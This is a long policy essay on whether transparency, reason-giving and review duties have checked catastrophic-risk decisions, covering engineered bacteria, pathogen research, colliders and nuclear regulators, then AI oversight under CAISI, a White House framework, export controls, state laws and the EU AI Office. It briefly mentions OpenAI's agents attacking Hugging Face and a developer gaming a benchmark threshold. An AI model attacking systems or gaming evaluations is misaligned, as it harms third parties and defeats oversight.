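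In 2023, OpenAI's board had the power to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, but not enough power to keep him out. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, the directors owed stockholders no duty to increase profits, which was supposed to leave them free to act. But Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who owned valuable equity pressed successfully for Altman's return.

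## Have these duties restrained catastrophic risk where public bodies decide?

Public agencies owe duties that mission boards do not, but they too can give way to pressure. Their record can be checked in four fields where people feared an official decision might cause enormous harm: engineered bacteria, pathogen experiments, particle colliders and nuclear power.

### Engineered bacteria in a potato field

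In 1974 biologists who had learned to splice genes from one organism into another asked their colleagues to suspend some of this work until they understood the dangers. That October the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which met in public and recorded its votes. The judge in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* described its members as mainly eminent scientists in the field, though in 1978 NIH had added people who knew about law, public attitudes and the environment.

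NIH's first guidelines, in 1976, banned the release of engineered organisms outdoors. The accompanying environmental statement warned that such an organism might find a niche, multiply and keep spreading after the experiment ended. Two years later, NIH allowed its director to make exceptions, after public notice and with the committee's advice.

In September 1982, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley, asked NIH for an exception so that they could apply altered bacteria to potatoes, tomatoes and beans. They hoped these bacteria would displace the natural strains, which trigger frost on leaves. NIH announced the request and invited comments, but received none. Committee members asked about missing information and possible effects on rainfall, then voted seven to five in favour, with two abstentions. The director put off his decision. The scientists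 cut the number of sites from six to one, and in April 1983 the committee approved the new plan 19 to 0.

Disagreement among scientists was the first thing that reduced the risk. They might have disagreed in private too, but a recorded vote of seven to five was probably harder for the director to ignore.

The Foundation on Economic Trends, run by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, then sued with other groups under the National Environmental Policy Act. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984), halted the experiment a week before it was due to start. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit agreed in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). Judge J. Skelly Wright found that the only record of NIH considering what would happen if the bacteria spread was one sentence in the committee's minutes, which an evaluator had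 taken almost word for word from the applicants' proposal. According to that sentence, few living bacteria would travel and natural processes would limit their survival, with no mention of what those few might do.

NIH had named dispersal as a hazard in its 1976 statement, which hurt its case because it could not now ignore that hazard. Frederick Schauer would have expected this. But Wright's court lifted a wider ban on NIH approving any other release, since NIH could still assess each one properly.

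The court heard these objections even though the Foundation had not raised them with NIH when it had the chance. Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but was annoyed that the Foundation had waited. He thought NIH would probably have answered if the Foundation had written in time, and he warned that delays from litigation could cripple a promising science.

He has a point about this experiment. Lindow planted his treated potatoes in April 1987, almost three years late, and no harm is known to have followed. The lawsuit served the law's purpose by making an agency study a danger it had skipped, but there was probably no disaster to prevent. The duty did not become a permanent veto either. ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986) records that a court upheld the Environmental Protection Agency's permit for another test of altered bacteria. ELR's *Foundation on Economic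 Trends v. Bowen* (1989) records that NIH won a case about its revised guidelines because new developments had not added to the risks it had already examined.

Advanced Genetic Sciences, a private company developing the same kind of bacteria, did worse. In 1985 it injected them into trees on the roof of its Oakland offices without permission. The public found out about a year later, and the Environmental Protection Agency suspended the company's permit and fined it.

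NIH both funded genetic research and decided which genetic research was safe, a conflict of interest that section 208 does not cover. Congress's technology office warned about the conflict at the time, and the appeals court cited that warning in a footnote.

In 2019 NIH ended the committee's review of individual experiments, leaving that work largely to universities' biosafety committees. NIH (2026) has since proposed to replace the guidelines. It held six regional listening sessions before drafting the new policy and took comments on the draft until 19 October.

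### Approvals that nobody announced

The bird flu experiments on ferrets that caused the 2011 publishing dispute also led to a fight over funding. In 2014 the government stopped paying for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. KPBS's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017) reported that the moratorium ended three years later.

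Under the new system, agencies sent risky proposals to a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) before funding them. The panel's members were federal officials, so the law on open meetings of outside advisers did not apply. Outside the process, only the government's biosecurity advisers and a few members of Congress knew who the members were, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, by U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns against such research.

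In 2018 the panel approved two bird flu projects at the laboratories that had made the ferret viruses, one at the University of Wisconsin and one in the Netherlands. The public learned of the approvals in February 2019 from a report in *Science* (summarised in KFF's *Controversial experiments that could make bird flu more risky poised to resume*). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security objected in *The Washington Post*, arguing that people had to be kept informed about work that could start a pandemic by accident (recounted in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Transparency needed around potentially dangerous experiments on deadly viruses*).

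HHS and NIH soon published descriptions of the two projects but not the reviews of their risks, according to UW–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*. Those reviews may have contained good answers to the critics. *Why The Scientific Debate Over A UW Bird Flu Study Isn't Going Away* (Cushman 2019) explained that the Wisconsin laboratory hoped to lay the groundwork for an early warning system for flu pandemics. But nobody outside the government could see how the panel had weighed that possible benefit against the chance of an escape. Lipsitch and Inglesby had nothing comparable to the minutes that Rifkin's lawyers used to show that NIH had skipped a question.

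Press coverage therefore informed the public but did not change the approvals. In December 2019 an air hose came loose from the protective gear of a trainee working with ferrets in the Wisconsin laboratory. The university decided that the trainee had not been exposed, and NIH heard about the incident two months later, the journalist Alison Young reported in 2023. There is no sign that anybody was infected.

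Officials did reconsider the secrecy. WHYY's *How much should the public be told about research into risky viruses?* described a meeting in Bethesda, Maryland, to debate how much to disclose about the experiments and the reasoning behind decisions on them. This seems to have changed little. In 2026 GAO, Congress's audit office, found that HHS could refuse funding and generally identified an experiment's risks and checked the precautions, but still did not always share key information with the public. The audit covered oversight from 2019 to 2024, according to CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research*.

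An earlier audit had found that agencies had to refer proposals they "reasonably anticipated" would create or involve the most dangerous pathogens, but that nobody had defined the phrase. A project could therefore escape the panel if the agency that wanted to fund it read the phrase narrowly. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds* reports the auditors' conclusion in January 2023 that HHS could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should.

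The Biden administration wrote a replacement policy in 2024 that was due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. That month President Trump ordered a different one and suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that is likely enough to produce any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one.

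Research that only might have such an outcome goes to a single review body, which should normally make its recommendation within 90 days. The body must publish a report on its recommendations every year, leaving out sensitive material. That is more than the old panel published, but a yearly report can arrive long after an experiment has begun. The policy also calls the body "independent third-party" but leaves the agencies that fund the research to set it up.

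The government also did not have to seek public comment first, because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters relating to grants from its notice-and-comment requirements. HHS had promised in 1971 to follow those requirements for grants anyway, but it withdrew the promise in March 2025.

After publication, scientists complained mostly about problems that a comment period is good at fixing. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) says that even some supporters of tighter rules feared the vague wording would cause confusion. One of them, Lipsitch, told a reporter that the policy might prove both too loose and too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to frighten people away from infectious disease research in general.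 About half of the 40 projects that the government had halted in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

Even the timetable is unclear. The policy gives agencies 180 days to write their detailed guidance, while NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* gives 120. The suspension lasts until both the guidance and the review body exist.

Some critics of the research were delighted all the same. Wain-Hobson, who has warned about such experiments for years, praised the government in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* for not relying on a fixed list of pathogens, since no list could cover everything biologists might come up with. But the Los Angeles Times' *Restrictions on gain of function research have hobbled H5N1 bird flu fight* (2024) quoted a virologist who said that without this kind of work scientists were "flying in the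 dark" about bird flu. If she is right, stopping an experiment also carries a risk of catastrophe, and nobody else can correct a regulator's comparison of the two risks if the regulator never publishes it.

Most of these rules apply only to recipients of federal funding. Other companies are encouraged, but not required, to adopt similar procedures, and Jones Day (2026) notes that stopping all such research would require legislation. The policy also does not cover purely computational work unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concerns.

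### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999 newspapers reported that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might destroy the planet. The main worry was a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might turn everything it touched into more of itself. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate, and they released their review that year and published it in a journal in 2000.

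They argued from theory that a dangerous strangelet was extremely unlikely. They also had evidence that depended less on theory. The Moon has survived billions of years of being hit by cosmic rays, which include fast atomic nuclei from space.

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, published similar reviews of its Large Hadron Collider in 2003 and 2008. The Moon argument was weaker for black holes. A tiny one made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Moon or the Earth, whereas one made by two colliding beams might move slowly enough to stay. The physicists therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap even the fast ones. Many of these stars are very old, which suggests that such black holes do not destroy them. The 2008 review concluded that there was no basis for concern.

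Physicists from the field wrote nearly all of this, and most of the 2008 authors worked at CERN. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, accepted that the experiments were very probably safe but thought that his colleagues had been careless about what "safe" meant. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), he took a calculation by three other physicists that put the chance of disaster below 1 in 50 million. They had found this reassuring. With six billion people alive, Kent pointed out, it allowed for up to 120 expected deaths:

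6,000,000,000 × 1/50,000,000 = 120

Few laboratories would get permission for an experiment expected to kill 120 people, yet the most cautious bound in the Brookhaven review allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. Kent calculated that matching ordinary policy on radiation would require an annual risk of catastrophe of no more than about one in a thousand trillion, even without counting future generations. He wanted people with no stake in the experiment to help agree on an acceptable limit well before anyone built the machine.

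Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, made the related complaint in *Catastrophe* (2004) that nobody had properly compared the collider's scientific benefits with even a tiny chance of extinction. He proposed a federal board that could forbid experiments posing an undue risk to human survival. Eric Johnson, a law professor, argued in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that judges who could not assess the physics could still usefully examine whether the experts' careers depended on the machine, whether the experts were prone to groupthink, and how often their argument for its safety had changed.

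The physicists had a good reply on the physics. Brookhaven's reviewers said their confidence rested on theory, not only on the numerical bounds Kent had criticised. CERN's reviewers estimated that cosmic rays hitting Earth had already produced the equivalent of at least 100,000 of its experimental programmes. Their papers were public, and a young physicist who found a serious mistake in them would have become famous. But this doesn't answer Kent's point about who sets the limit. The years of safe operation don't answer it either, because a reckless decision would usually have turned out just as well.

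The opponents could not get a court to consider any of this. In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, demanding an environmental impact statement before CERN switched the collider on. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), without deciding whether the machine was dangerous. The United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9%, and had no vote on CERN's council. Gillmor ruled that this was too little money and control to make the collider a "major Federal action" that needed such a statement.

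Gillmor ruled on 26 September, 16 days after the first beam had gone round the ring. The appeal lasted until August 2010, when the collider was already running at record energies. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reproduces the judgment. The judges held that a speculative fear of future harm did not give Wagner standing, and that the alleged injury, "destruction of the earth", was not attributable to the US government's failure to draft an environmental impact statement.

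The Atlantic Legal Foundation's *But the World Might Explode* called Wagner's suit a recycled attempt at a "judicial veto of valuable research", because it largely repeated claims about Brookhaven. The foundation was probably right that Wagner would have lost a fair hearing on the physics, but a plaintiff with a much better argument would have lost in the same way. CERN is an intergovernmental organisation with immunity from national courts, and European courts turned away similar complaints.

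CERN therefore resembled a mission board more than an agency. It gave full reasons voluntarily, and its own people judged whether those reasons were good enough.

### Reactor hearings in America

American nuclear regulators have owed all five duties for decades. The best example of a hearing that changed their minds took place in 1972 and 1973, when the Atomic Energy Commission was writing rules for emergency cooling systems. These systems are meant to stop a reactor from melting if it loses its normal coolant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, then a small group, could question the commission's witnesses. The hearings took 125 days and filled more than 22,000 pages.

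Several of the commission's own safety experts turned out to doubt the calculations. The final rule lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel in an accident from 2,300°F to 2,200°F, and required more conservative calculations. The critics thought this inadequate, but they had put doubts on the public record that the commission's management would have preferred to keep internal. In 1974 Congress split the commission's promotional and regulatory work between separate agencies.

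Hearings on individual plants have occasionally mattered too. In January 1984, a licensing board for the first time refused permission to operate a finished reactor, at Byron in Illinois. Local objectors, including a branch of the League of Women Voters, had challenged the quality of the construction, and the board agreed that the owner had not supervised its contractors properly. After more inspections, the board approved the plant that October.

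These duties did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The presidential commission that investigated it found that regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid too little attention to small failures and to how operators would react. Objectors can dispute what is in the application, but in this case neither side had thought to argue about most of the danger.

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant came close to a serious accident. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff suspected cracks in tubes passing through the lids of several reactors. They drafted an order to close Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year, but the commission let it run until mid-February. In March 2002 workers found that acid had eaten through the six-inch steel lid, leaving only a lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the reactor's pressure.

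The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense was a major cause of the delay. The duties gave outsiders little ability to influence the decision, because the commission had held no hearing and a court would probably have treated the failure to issue the order as a matter of enforcement discretion. The owner later admitted that employees had misled the commission about the condition of the lid, and paid $28 million.

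### Capture, and Japan's regulator

"Regulatory capture" usually means that an agency has come to serve the industry it oversees, though people often apply the term to any decision they dislike. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it, so a bad mistake alone does not qualify. Industry can exert this influence by lobbying, offering jobs or controlling what the regulator knows. By this definition, Davis-Besse is a plausible case of capture over one decision, while what regulators overlooked before Three Mile Island looks more like error.

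An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament found regulatory capture on a much larger scale after the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, when a tsunami cut off power to a nuclear plant and three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The commission, led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor, had the power to demand documents and questioned witnesses in public. It reported in July 2012 that the accident was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO).

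The nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. According to the commission, the agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a wave higher than the Fukushima site could knock out all its electricity, but the agency ordered no protection. In the early 1990s, another regulator considered whether plants should prepare for a long blackout, and asked the power companies to write the explanation of why this was unnecessary. The safety agency also learned of precautions that American regulators had required after the September 2001 attacks, which might have helped at Fukushima, but did not pass them on to the companies.

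TEPCO calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at its Fukushima Daiichi plant, which was built to withstand about six. It gave Japan's nuclear safety agency that figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck.

Japan, like America, had legal ways to hold its regulators accountable. It had a freedom of information law from 2001, and its courts were in one respect more generous than American ones. In 1992 its Supreme Court allowed people living up to 58 kilometres from a reactor to challenge the reactor's licence. Residents brought many such cases, but before the disaster they won only two notable rulings against reactors, in 2003 and 2006, and higher courts reversed both. Judges mostly accepted the regulators' expert opinion, as the American Supreme Court did in *Baltimore Gas*, and a court that does this will adopt the industry's view if the experts have adopted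 it.

A 2022 judgment by Japan's Supreme Court also weakens the claim that a better regulator would have prevented the meltdowns. The court held that the state was not liable to evacuees because the tsunami was larger than forecast and came from a different direction, so a sea wall built to the forecast would probably have failed. One judge dissented, arguing that the regulator could also have required watertight buildings. The dissent seems more persuasive, since the commission's findings about blackouts didn't depend on predicting the tsunami's exact size.

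In 2012 Japan replaced the agency with one that is outside the ministry and holds its main meetings in public. In November 2024 the new agency refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, at Tsuruga, because there might be an active fault under it.

### How far four records can go

In these cases, the duties had the most effect when someone outside the agency understood the subject, could see the agency's own papers, and could put questions to a body with the power to delay action. Rifkin's foundation met these conditions well enough in 1984, as did the scientists at the emergency cooling hearings. Lipsitch and Inglesby had the expertise but couldn't see the papers. No court would hear CERN's critics, although they had the papers. Japanese residents did get a court hearing, but the judges trusted the regulator.

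This pattern fits the cases well partly because it was drawn from them. The cases come from only four fields, which are well known because they produced lawsuits, inquiries or newspaper stories. An agency that quietly rejected a dangerous proposal after reading a good comment would leave much less evidence, and so would one whose carelessness never had consequences. Catastrophes are also so rare that decades without one provide little evidence about whether anyone's procedures were working. Near misses such as Davis-Besse are more informative, but regulators and companies don't always publish them.

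The comparison also lacks a private control, since no mission board has licensed reactors or decided whether to release the first engineered bacteria. Nobody can say that one would have done worse. Advanced Genetic Sciences and the owner of Davis-Besse behaved badly, but they were ordinary companies, not mission boards. A conscientious board of trustees might well have asked what the potato bacteria would do if they spread, but NIH's committee was also conscientious, and it approved the experiment 19 to 0 without establishing the answer.

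## Do these duties bind the public bodies that now oversee AI?

The agencies that licensed reactors and approved bacteria had statutes setting out what they owed the public. Most of the federal officials who now examine AI models before release have no such statute and work through agreements with the companies. Several of the five duties apply only when an agency makes a binding decision.

### Testing by agreement

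The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the federal government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in 2024, and NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so its staff can measure what someone could do with a model after getting past them.

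Few outsiders get access as good as CAISI's, and a part-time director on a safety committee may not either. But CAISI can't demand it. A company can decline to hand over a model, and it can release one that did badly in the tests.

CAISI has few of these duties because it has so little power. The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that courts can review an agency's action only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A test result has no legal consequences, so probably nobody could sue over it. CAISI also makes no rules for the public to comment on and no release decisions that it would have to explain. FOIA applies to CAISI, but under *Critical Mass* it can probably withhold most of what companies give it voluntarily. It also does some of its testing in classified settings.

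CAISI can still publish results when it chooses. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart released joint reports on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model, and in September 2025 it released an unflattering evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI depends on American companies' cooperation, which gives it a reason to be blunter about a Chinese company.

In the release example, CAISI's testers might confirm that the model helps an amateur make a biological weapon. They could tell the company and the rest of the government, but the company could still release the model the next day.

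### A framework the public can't read

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for scrutinising the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count, using a classified benchmark. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

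The benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so the order might not cover the model in the release example. No matter how useful that model was to someone making a pathogen, it might be covered only if it was also good at hacking.

Officials went through the finished framework with leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August and do not plan to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. The company's employees would have limited access to a model during its review. This could be a valuable safeguard, because OpenAI's agents were running partly on an unreleased model when they attacked Hugging Face.

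The law makes this secrecy fairly easy. Officials probably did not have to invite public comments, because the APA exempts policy statements and military functions. FOIA normally requires agencies to publish their general policies, but it doesn't cover the President's closest advisers, and a 1959 statute lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities. A requester could ask the Treasury or the government's cybersecurity agency instead, but would probably get a refusal or a heavily blacked-out copy.

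Critics with very different politics objected to keeping the rulebook private. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) quoted Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter AI rules, arguing that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wanted a civilian agency to do the job so that people could see and question its work.

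A developer who knew the benchmark's questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, which is a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret. That argument doesn't justify withholding the definition of a covered model or the rules for choosing which partners get early access.

### The letter to Anthropic

Ten days after the order disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign.

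The department sent the letter confidentially and without warning, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg published it four days later. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, yet it restricted nearly every foreigner and did not explain which military uses the department feared. The essay also gives a reason to doubt that using a model over the internet counts as an export, which is that the user never receives the model. The department's best reply is probably that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers, a danger Anthropic has often warned about.

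Congress asked questions about the action. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called it a significant new use of export controls. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of those controls, said that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). By then the department had lifted the restrictions, after a national security review in which Anthropic took part, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

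The department could act with so little procedure because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the APA's requirements on public comment and its provisions on judicial review. The Act also keeps much of the licensing information confidential. A challenger can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June. Lifting the controls may have left the court with nothing to decide.

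OpenAI was evidently aware of this when it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. In July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that threats had made the voluntary scheme compulsory. It accepted that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it wanted Congress to attach mandatory disclosure and judicial review to any such power.

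Two episodes are weak evidence of a licensing system, but they show that the government can hold back a release. No public record shows OpenAI's SSC ever doing so. But a company that is refused a reactor licence gets reasons and can go to court. OpenAI received a request. A company that complies with a request has no order to challenge, and the public can't tell whether officials delayed the right model for a good reason.

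### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. It is also to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive everyone's reports.

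Infosecurity Magazine notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps in it.

The administration met the companies again on 3 December and announced dates. CNA (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Each "will aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, and the companies committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by the same day. They also agreed to announce a process for putting those controls in place.

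Neither the accord nor the announced milestones require a company to publish its safety auditor's findings. Under the accord, the safety auditor reports to a committee of directors, who could keep an alarming report to themselves. By contrast, a listed company must publish its financial auditor's opinion on its accounts, and a separate board inspects financial auditors.

The accord could still improve what happens inside the companies. An auditor who reports directly to OpenAI's SSC would give it a source of information besides management. How much this helps depends largely on who chooses the auditor and whether management can dismiss one for unwelcome findings. But the accord leaves the final judgment to directors, and the original problem was that they are not accountable to the public.

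BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues that review under the June order lets officials and companies exchange information, but that accountability also needs standards, openness and an independent way to check conduct against commitments. BBB recommends independent self-regulation as well as law. It has an interest in that recommendation because it runs such programmes for other industries, but its distinction between review and accountability is sound.

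A company that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it would risk action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials leading the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force will consult consumer, religious and public interest groups, among others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Outsiders can therefore submit their views, but nobody has to respond to them.

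### California, New York and Illinois

State laws impose firmer duties, mostly on the companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe what outside evaluators contributed. They can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe the kind of material they removed and justify removing it.

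California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This resembles the explanation *State Farm* requires of an agency that reverses itself, but SB 53 provides no court review of the justification. The requirement may not have covered Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause, since the company keeps a separate framework for complying with SB 53.

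Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Every three months, the largest developers send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law exempts all these reports from public records requests. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. Members of the public can report an incident to the office, but only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking the law. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

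New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish an annual report. The attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Much of what the new office receives will probably stay confidential, because New York's freedom of information law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and records that could endanger someone's life if released.

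Neither law requires an outside audit, but Illinois's SB 315 does, and Crowell & Moring note that California passed laws in October 2026 to validate AI auditors. A state-backed audit requirement is more valuable than the accord's because a company can't quietly abandon it. As with the accord, the public benefits much less if only the company and a few officials see the results.

In the release example, California's law would give the public an account of the company's tests, which is more than anyone can demand from the SSC or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the law would not let the state stop the release, so no state official would have to explain a decision to allow it.

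### The AI Office in Brussels

The European Union's AI Office comes closest to an ordinary regulator. It is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and require the company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

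The EU's treaties require the Commission to give reasons when it uses these powers to make a binding decision, and it must hear the company before imposing a fine. The company can ask the EU's courts to annul the decision. Other people can sue only if the decision concerns them directly and individually, a test the residents of French Polynesia failed. Any EU resident can complain to the European Ombudsman, who can investigate and criticise bad administration but can't overturn a decision.

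The office has also consulted more widely than its American counterparts. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations helped draft the code of practice it published in July 2025, which tells developers how they can comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code.

Article 78 of the Act also obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets, source code and information whose release would harm security or an investigation. But the public can request EU documents, and the public interest sometimes outweighs commercial secrecy, as it did with the glyphosate studies. Nobody yet knows how the courts will reconcile these rules for a model's safety tests. Even the reasons for a decision may stay private at first, because the treaties require the Commission to send a decision to the company it addresses but not to publish it. In competition cases the Commission usually publishes a version without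 the business secrets, and it could do the same here.

The duty to give reasons is also weakest if the office examines the model and does nothing, which is when the duty matters most in the release example. The office would have made no decision to explain, and a worried resident of Lyon would have little more chance of forcing it to make one than the woman in Oakland.

### Federal agencies since January 2025

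An American AI agency with a proper statute would have more duties than CAISI, but the system of oversight around it has changed a good deal in two years. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies. He did not give Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal that a 2022 law required. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them because he could give notice and dismiss them again. Defenders pointed out that Ronald Reagan had also replaced the inspectors general he inherited. Still, an inspector general traced the delay at the Davis-Besse reactor to a wish to save the owner money, and an official who fears dismissal may be less willing to publish such a finding.

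In April 2025 Trump told agencies to repeal regulations that they considered unlawful under ten recent Supreme Court decisions, and to skip notice and comment where the "good cause" exception allowed it. The White House reasoned that comments are unnecessary when the law requires a repeal anyway. This is convincing if a court has already struck down the rule. Otherwise, commenters would want to dispute whether the rule is unlawful.

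The Supreme Court made the largest change in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In March 2025 Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming any of the grounds the statute required. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court upheld his power to do this, six to three, and overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners from such dismissals.

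Chief Justice John Roberts defended the result as a form of accountability. He wrote that officials who exercise the President's power must answer to the President, who answers to the people. In his view, commissioners who are free of the President often become more subservient to Congress rather than neutral experts. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law group, welcomed the return of oversight to the President and, through him, to the public in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*. In Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations, told NPR that every agency has to belong to one of the three branches of government, so none can be independent. Slaughter had argued in the same report that independence lets commissioners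 decide on the merits and the facts.

The ruling has limits. On the same day, the Court let members of the Federal Reserve's board keep their for-cause removal protection. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, found that hard to reconcile with the majority's reasoning. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court has never questioned general procedural laws such as the APA. An agency whose head the President can dismiss still has to explain its rules, take comments on them and defend them in court. Congress could also require a minimum number of commissioners, or a supermajority, before an agency acts.

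The ruling changes little for CAISI, the NSA or the Commerce Department, whose leaders the President could already dismiss. It matters more for the FTC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and for any commission that Congress might create to license AI models. Congress probably can't protect such commissioners from dismissal if they displease a president who wants a model released.

Roberts's argument fits Mark Bovens's definition of accountability fairly well, since the President can question officials, judge them and dismiss them. The link to the voters is weaker. They choose a president every four years on hundreds of issues at once, and a president in his second term can't stand again. They also can't punish a decision they don't know about, so someone who accepts Roberts's view should want the June framework published so that voters can read it.

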